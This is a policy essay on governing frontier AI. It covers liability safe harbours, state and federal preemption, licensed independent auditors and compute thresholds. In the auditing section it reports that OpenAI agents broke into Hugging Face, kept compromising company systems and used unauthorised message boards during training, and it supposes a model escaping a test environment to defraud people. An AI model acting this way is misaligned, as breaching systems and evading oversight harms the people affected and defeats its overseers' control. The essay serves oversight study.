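Dean Ball (2025) doubts that either courts or a central regulator should set the standards for developing frontier AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written before he joined OpenAI, he expects a central regulator to attract lobbying from AI companies and from doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. He thinks the regulator would probably be slow to adopt new technology and might be underfunded. His example of underfunding is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Congress hasn't given the bureau the funds it needs, even though both parties have supported the controls.

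Ball's objection to liability mainly concerns misuse by customers. Someone who loses money in a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would stay in that business for long. The law usually makes companies pay only for harms they could reasonably foresee, but almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

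The comparison with telephones may not hold, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while a telephone company can't stop people from lying over the phone. Judges could rule either way on AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have recently allowed suits against manufacturers for failing to install reasonable safeguards against misuse, but that states differ over whether gun makers can be liable for mass shootings.

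Ball's other objections are more practical. Plaintiffs tend to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another was more at fault. Companies that publish their model weights can never guard against misuse as well as those that keep them private, so courts might always find them careless. And if legislators do not act, "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic" would set the first real standards for AI, in whatever order the accidents occurred.

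He proposes the following arrangement instead:

- A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. Applicants must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
- A developer may choose to join one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies that it meets the standards.
- A certified developer gets a safe harbour, meaning that nobody can sue it in tort, the law of civil injuries, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
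- A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
- The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that neglects its duties.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that they try different methods and keep costs down. They might also compete by being lenient. To discourage this, he proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses the safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

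The safe harbour wouldn't cover harm that a developer causes by using its own models. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue. This exception matters given the database break-ins Ziosi described. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would also continue to apply.

In Shavell's terms, Ball is proposing regulation by private regulators. It could solve the problem of the company that can't pay, because a certifier could insist on the $30 million precaution whatever the company's assets. The commission would need to recognise which organisations know what a safe model looks like, even if it doesn't know itself. Ball would put the heads of federal science and technology agencies on it. If a state adopted the plan, the members might include its attorney general and the leaders of its public universities. He concedes that some of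 the private bodies' staff would probably come from AI companies and might still have money in them. He suggests making them sell those holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and limiting their share of the staff. The case for licensed verifiers doesn't depend on the safe harbour, since a government could require outside checks without offering anything in return.

### Should Washington displace the states?

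Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, raised another objection to liability in 2025. According to Weil's reply, Frazier argued that state governments and judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that a patchwork of state rules would discourage innovation and hurt smaller developers. He supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

Weil accepts that governments know little about managing AI risk, but he draws the opposite conclusion, because liability uses the companies' expertise. He also thinks the patchwork problem is smaller for liability than for regulation, because basic negligence principles are much the same in every state and strict liability prescribes no procedures that could differ between states. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident, and expect that states could treat developers quite differently, especially over misuse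 by third parties. Weil sees a case for making the liability rules federal, but he objects to a moratorium that would remove the states' rules without replacing them.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws with federal law, which is known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). By March 2026, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* counted two failed attempts to attach preemption to unrelated bills.

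President Trump tried to limit state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. By May 2026 the Justice Department had created the task force, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 was only a four-page set of recommendations to Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and EPIC's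 objection that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

The administration has also turned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but unlike a large developer's framework under SB 53, it is not enforceable in court.

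In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable law, which should include ordinary negligence. The bill would therefore limit states' use of disclosure tools more than their use of liability.

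Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes by the end of the month, and she may go ahead without him.

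A new federal law still looks unlikely. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the Democrats have too few senators to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes, and too few members in either chamber to override a veto. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted before the election that Democrats would reject broad preemption and that Trump was unlikely to sign a bill without it. The executive order, the task force and the state laws all remain in place.

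The arguments haven't changed much either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 conference where the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers said that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but criticised a three-year freeze on state law, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

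### Can protection from lawsuits and liability coexist?

Weil's approach depends on developers fearing lawsuits, and Ball's safe harbour would remove much of that fear for those that join his scheme. If a criminal misused a model to write a destructive computer worm, a developer that had released the model with poor safeguards might ordinarily have to pay for the damage. Under the safe harbour, it would pay nothing unless it had been grossly negligent or worse, so the public would depend on the private body having demanded good safeguards.

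Ball's scheme also needs liability, because protection from lawsuits is worth only as much as the lawsuits would cost. Take the company with $2 billion again, and suppose the $10 billion harm would come from misuse. If it stays outside the scheme and does nothing, its expected damages are 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. If it joins a body that insists on the precaution, it spends $30 million. Joining would save money only for a company that could pay more than $3 billion in damages. Ball expects certification to bring in customers too, which might make joining worthwhile for other companies, but on liability alone his scheme would tend to attract those that already had the most reason to be careful.

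He is open to a weaker version, in which the safe harbour ends once property damage exceeds a threshold such as $500 million. For a company with $2 billion, that would restore liability for harms between $500 million and $2 billion, the range where liability works as intended. The company wouldn't have to pay for smaller harms, even though it could. For harms far above $2 billion, it would again face only a fraction of the cost, so legislators would still need compulsory insurance or a direct rule.

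Another version would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and a victim could try to disprove this. That is closer to how courts already treat compliance with regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution about any shield that depends on following a set standard, because such a shield gives companies less reason to improve on the standard while knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage. A rebuttable presumption would give them more reason to do so than full immunity would, but Ball admits that some developers might then decline to join.

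## The case that someone independent must check

Ball would protect developers from some lawsuits if they submit to outside audits. Other scholars and campaigners think the outside check is the essential part, whatever a government offers in return. They object that tools requiring little government expertise rely on developers to count their own compute, run their own tests and notice when something goes wrong.

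One mistake can also hide others. Suppose a company calculates, perhaps through an honest error, that its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, when the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁶. By its own figure it isn't a frontier developer under any of the three state laws, so it sends no incident notices and publishes no transparency reports, and officials have no file on it. A large developer causes a similar problem if it gives its model an easy test for biological risk and publishes the reassuring result, because that result will match its safety framework.

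Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The act had been in force for seven months by then.

European campaigners have a similar complaint, although the EU has stronger legal powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the letter, and two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations,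 including compute figures and evaluation results.

The European Commission can already evaluate a model itself and even remove one from the market, but it needs enough skilled people to use those powers. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. Those are sensible questions, but the companies will supply the answers, so the Commission needs another way to check whether the count is complete.

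Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more wouldn't solve this. Companies have good reason to keep some details confidential, and many of the others are hard to understand without training. Published results also tend to omit the exact test conditions, and an outsider can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues want specialists to examine the private material and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's books. Several of them work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the answer, but that doesn't weaken their point about confidentiality.

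In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for independent supervision of frontier models (Infostart, *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, didn't sign. He thinks the recent incidents mostly show engineering mistakes, not an existential danger. He may be right, but inspectors in other industries spend much of their time on engineering mistakes, so this is a weak reason to do without them.

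### Public bodies that do the testing

A government can employ the specialists itself or pay a public institution to do so. New York has split the work between DIGIT, its new oversight office, and the evaluation centre at Binghamton University. The split may make hiring easier, since a university can offer researchers a kind of career that a banking regulator can't.

How much the centre learns will depend on what companies let it see. The RAISE Act requires documents but no audit. The centre's staff can read the frameworks and test any model sold to the public, but they may need a company's permission to examine a model it uses only internally. Internal models matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and most of the agents that investigators studied ran on a model OpenAI used internally.

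The EU's AI Office has hired outside researchers for its oversight work, including some from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to a Politico article relayed in 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*. Hungary has proposed going further by placing external evaluators inside developers' laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

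A public evaluator doesn't depend on developers for business, and voters can hold someone responsible for its decisions. But it has to recruit from the same small group of people as everyone else. METR staff, for example, have investigated OpenAI, advised the EU and helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Michael Chen, one of that paper's METR authors, is now at California's Office of Emergency Services.

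### A market in regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that the public sector will build the tools it needs to regulate AI. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They first circulated the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2.

Hadfield and Clark see two faults in the existing choices. Legislators and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit. They call the second fault a democratic deficit, because if governments leave the requirements to industry bodies, private organisations end up deciding how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster or cheaper services.

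In their scheme, the government first decides what outcome it wants and leaves the method open. The outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank's system may approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars.

Private firms then develop methods and apply for licences to regulate. A firm that wants to regulate AI in hiring, for example, would have to show that its approach meets the government's goal of non-discrimination. Once licensed, it could write rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations, as a public agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expect firms to invent new techniques. A firm regulating banks might build its own machine-learning tools and require each bank to open its transactions and AI systems to regular automated sampling.

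Companies in the regulated industry must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. A regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way of reaching the government's target should win clients. A lenient regulator might also win clients, so the government keeps auditing the regulators against the outcomes it set and makes rules for how they compete.

Ball's private bodies look similar, but a developer could ignore them if it gave up the safe harbour. Hadfield and Clark would make the purchase compulsory. They also hope that one private regulator could hold licences in many countries and adapt its service to each, so that governments wouldn't have to agree on common rules first. They concede that regulatory markets won't work everywhere. Eric Schmidt, who once wanted the companies to set reasonable boundaries, argued for a market in AI testing firms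 in a 2024 essay that Hadfield and Clark cite.

### What California and Illinois have adopted

California has come closest to trying the idea, and Hadfield is one of the four experts advising the governor on it. Two new laws provide the basis, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk.

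A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the governor signed SB 813, says the bill would have a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission write two sets of standards for auditors to apply. Auditors would use the minimum standards to test whether a system meets California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards to test whether it substantially exceeds them and reflects emerging best practice. The commission would also decide how to suspend auditors or remove them from the register, and which qualified auditors could become verification organisations.

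Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 told state agencies to speed up work on both laws. His office was then also considering whether to place independent verifiers inside frontier companies, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes. The recommendations that followed in November would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the division of labour:

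- The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency.
- Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continuously, with sufficient access to their models.
- The verifiers would give state regulators their findings without redactions.

The legislature would have to pass all of this. The governor's advisers asked for compulsory testing, which suggests that SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require it. For now, California therefore regulates a service that developers may not have to buy.

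Illinois will require large developers to buy a yearly audit from 2028, but the auditor will check compliance with the act, which largely requires companies to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. An honest auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that carefully followed a weak framework. Under California's proposals, the verifier would apply the state's own standard, which is harder to weaken, though somebody in state government has to know enough to write it.

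A yearly audit may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts its model or the software around it. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would also add continuous automated checks, and reviews after each major release or serious incident.

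### Can officials tell a good verifier from a poor one?

Licensing private verifiers appeals to governments partly because the verifiers hire the specialists. Brundage and colleagues list this among the advantages of private auditing, since it wouldn't rely entirely on governments to have the technical expertise. But a government that issues licences still has to decide which verifiers are good enough to receive one.

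Hadfield and Clark propose judging private regulators by their results. This could work well for bank fraud. Suppose one regulator's clients let through fraud in 0.5% of transactions and another's in 1%. After a million transactions each, the first group would have let through about 5,000 frauds and the second about 10,000. An official who knows nothing about machine learning could see which regulator is better.

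Suppose two verifiers each supervise three frontier developers. Each developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the better verifier and a 1% chance under the worse one. Over five years, the better verifier has a 93% chance of seeing no catastrophe among its developers, and the worse one has an 86% chance. There is about an 80% chance that neither sees one, which would leave the official with no results to tell them apart. Regulating verifiers by results therefore fails Coglianese and Lazer's condition that the government can measure those results, just as regulating developers by results does.

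The state would have to judge the verifiers by something else. It could count the smaller failures they missed, compare the findings of two verifiers who examined the same model separately, or plant a known flaw in a test system and see who finds it. An ordinary official can read the result of the planted-flaw test, but designing a flaw worth finding takes a specialist. Licensing therefore reduces the number of experts a government needs, because there are fewer verifiers to examine than models, tests and company procedures. The government would still need a few experts who are good enough to argue with the verifiers.

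Brundage and colleagues accept this and recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a nonprofit able to hire and adapt like a private organisation. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 is the best that anyone does now, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks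 across the whole organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the conclusions.

A scale like this would help an official write a licence or a contract, because "level 2" is easier to specify than a list of technical procedures. But levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. For now, even a skilled and honest auditor can't rule out deception by a determined company. An independent check should catch careless errors and make lying harder, but legislators may take "verified" to mean much more than that.

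### Staying on good terms with the laboratories

A capable verifier may still go easy on a company whose cooperation it needs. The news organisation CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had earlier warned against regarding its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as an audit. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access a proper audit would need.

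The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much more serious. METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

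| Subject | Terms of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Dates covered | June 26 to July 13, 2026, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions included | Which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed |
| Questions excluded | Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, whether safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI investigated and planned to fix it |
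| Time on site | Six days over three visits |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry |

The dates left out much of what OpenAI's agents did. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising the company's own systems after July 13. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but that their report barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. The researchers couldn't cover those failures because they had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

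Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned a single two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of records, with 1,196 transcripts of agents' work instead of about 285. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been directing much of the others' work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, that error might have gone into the published report.

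The investigators also depended on OpenAI in ways that no contract could easily remove. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they had to ask for data because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents under investigation.

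METR says in a footnote that it needs good working relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while it was drafting and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but readers can't tell which calls it would have made differently without it.

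### Who should choose and pay the verifier?

METR took no fee, so money doesn't explain the pressure it described. A verifier also needs access, and under a voluntary system the company decides whether to grant it again. An auditor in Illinois could obey the state's ban on financial ties to the developer and still worry about not being invited back.

California's advisers recommend that the state consider a better remedy for this, in which officials, rather than the companies, would assign evaluations to auditors. This needn't take much expertise, since an official could draw names from the list of licensed verifiers. A verifier's chance of further work would then not depend on how harsh its reports were. But assignment wouldn't guarantee the verifier a full set of transcripts, so the law would also have to give it a right to the records it asks for. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation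 of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong suggested compelling companies to accept investigators once an incident passes a certain severity, with the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

The advisers would also let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence or technical skill. Auditors would then have to worry about losing their licence as well as displeasing their clients. The state would still have to notice the decline, and it may hesitate to revoke a licence while so few organisations are qualified, because doing so could leave developers with nobody to check them.

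Their proposal on fees would leave auditors dependent on the companies they examine for their income. The state would add a surcharge to what AI companies pay their auditors, but CalMatters reports that the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI. Developers could instead pay into a fund from which the state paid the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want governments and others to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company, along with standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

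Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation in California's report. The state's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He made no such promise about licensing or assigning auditors in the statement CalMatters quoted.

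## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

An auditor can examine only the companies that the law covers. The EU and the three American states choose those companies mainly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the states. An official only has to compare a developer's total with the threshold, but how well this identifies the dangerous models depends on how developers calculate their totals and how closely compute corresponds to danger.

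### Counting the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. Researchers therefore commonly estimate training compute with this formula:

*C = 6ND*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6*ND* is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. The model is well above the EU's threshold but used little more than a third of the compute needed to reach the American one.

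The calculation depends on the model's design. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* is then the number in use. A model that uses 49 billion parameters per token needs about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, however many parameters it has in total. If it had a trillion and someone put that total into the formula, the result would be about 2 × 10²⁶, which is 20 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the American threshold.

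A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chips one week. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the developer has to estimate what share of their top speed they reached. Assuming 45% instead of 35% makes the total nearly 30% higher.

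In the EU, providers may choose either method, according to *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a summary of official guidance by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They should estimate the compute before pre-training, the main training run, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. The EU's total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

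### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. It relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers train it with more compute. A model that makes fewer errors is usually more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and its failures matter more because more people will depend on it.

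Compute is therefore three steps away from risk, and Heim and Koessler admit that the link at each step is loose. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 at each step, and each step depends only on the one before. The correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and defend it mostly on practical grounds.

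One advantage of using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because large runs are so expensive that they plan them carefully. A government can then require good security during training, before there is a finished model to steal. Tests of what a model can do come later because they need a model to test.

Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could adjust a model to score just below a benchmark limit without making it much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model. Outsiders can in principle check the figure too, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model or its training data.

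A compute threshold exempts developers who can't afford to train a model above it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that trend continues, the same run would cost roughly $18 million by late 2028, and the threshold would exempt fewer developers.

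Because the measure is crude, they would attach only modest duties to it, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. The developer might have to take some precautions as soon as a model crossed the threshold, but could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, does a thorough risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

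### A poor measure and a useful trigger

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the AI company Cohere, collects the main objections to compute thresholds. It summarises an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab. Cohere has a commercial interest in who gets regulated, but much of the primer's evidence is easy to check. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Better data, new model designs and improvements after pre-training can all raise a model's capability without much more compute.

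Cohere also points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text uses the same compute, so comparisons of size mainly show that a threshold based on parameters would be a bad idea.

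Hooker also objects that capability isn't the same as risk, because risk depends too on the training data, who uses the model and for what, and how well the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Training compute measures none of these. Heim and Koessler agree, but they argue that compute can be a poor measure of risk and still be a good way to decide which models to examine.

Suppose developers release 1,000 new models in a year, of which 20 are above the compute threshold. Five of the 1,000 are dangerous, and four of those five are above the threshold. The threshold is a poor measure of risk, because 16 of the 20 models above it are harmless, but it is a fairly good trigger for testing. Testing those 20 would find four of the five dangerous models while examining only 2% of all releases. To be sure of finding the fifth, testers would have to examine the other 980.

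*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, makes this argument in response to Governor Newsom. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks", regardless of the model's cost or compute. The article replies that every new model would then need expensive tests, which start-ups could least afford. It proposes that developers test every model above the compute threshold and that the government restrict only those that prove dangerous.

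Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies to dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold and go untested. Its importance depends on how many such models there are and what else the law does about them. The state laws do very little. A developer that has never used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model doesn't have to report a critical safety incident, even if its model escapes control and somebody dies. This exemption is hard to justify as a way of reducing developers' workload, since a company can recognize such an incident without expensive testing.

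The EU has a way to correct the compute threshold's mistakes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, lets a provider whose model has been designated ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

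These exceptions should make the EU's rule more precise, but it takes a specialist to decide whether a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations is less capable than its rivals, while anyone can read the number off a form. The Commission faces the same problem at a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which it uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. The model exceeds the threshold, but the Commission would not count it as general-purpose because it does only one task. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but the Commission still uses it because it knows of nothing more suitable at present.

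### Computing that the threshold misses

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute and ignoring later refinements, which typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. That advice is now dated because developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The reasoning models released since late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their skill from this training.

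The state laws avoid that mistake by counting reinforcement learning. But a developer may keep training a model for months after its release, and a routine update can push the total past 10²⁶. The developer therefore needs to keep a running count and decide whether the updated model is still the same model.

Even a correct count of training compute may not show which models are more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which is imprecise, is about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If both estimates are right, neither model reached the American threshold. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer because of some other model, but the state laws, which require a report with each new frontier model, wouldn't require one for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

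The threshold also excludes inference, the computing done when somebody uses a finished model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters aren't being adjusted. If the model that uses 49 billion parameters per token makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, writing 50,000 tokens each time, it performs about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a twenty-millionth of the EU's threshold. A user who can recognise the best of the 100 answers may get a much better result than one attempt would give, but the model's training total stays the same.

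Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that extra computation at the time of use could greatly reduce the training compute a capability requires. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more computation when it is used. He doesn't name a model that has achieved this, so the hundredfold saving is better read as a possibility than a measurement. He also describes how software around a model can make it more capable by giving it tools, a memory and repeated chances to act.

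Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order of 2023 and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them uses inference compute to decide who is covered. He didn't include the state laws, but their thresholds also count only training compute. Once a developer has crossed a training threshold, some of its duties still concern models in use, including incident reports and, in the states, summaries of the risks from internal use.

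Adding an inference threshold would be difficult. A training run is one long job by one company, while inference consists of enormous numbers of requests, many of them sent by other software. A model's total inference compute depends on how much its customers use it, so a harmless chatbot with millions of users could easily use more than a dangerous agent with ten. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found commercial technology in use for 15 of them. Most depend on a cooperative company running the model, and they are much less effective when people download a model and run it on their own machines.

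Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a more capable one, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities with much less compute. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies several ways to reach advanced capabilities below a training threshold, some of which build on existing models. Developers have a reason to distill models even if they aren't trying to avoid the law, because smaller models cost less to run.

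The EU's rule for companies that modify another company's model shows how a compute threshold can miss dangerous changes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these companies generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold for an entirely new model. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, usually at a small fraction of the cost. The rule therefore exempts a company that makes a small but dangerous modification along with the thousands of businesses that make minor adjustments.

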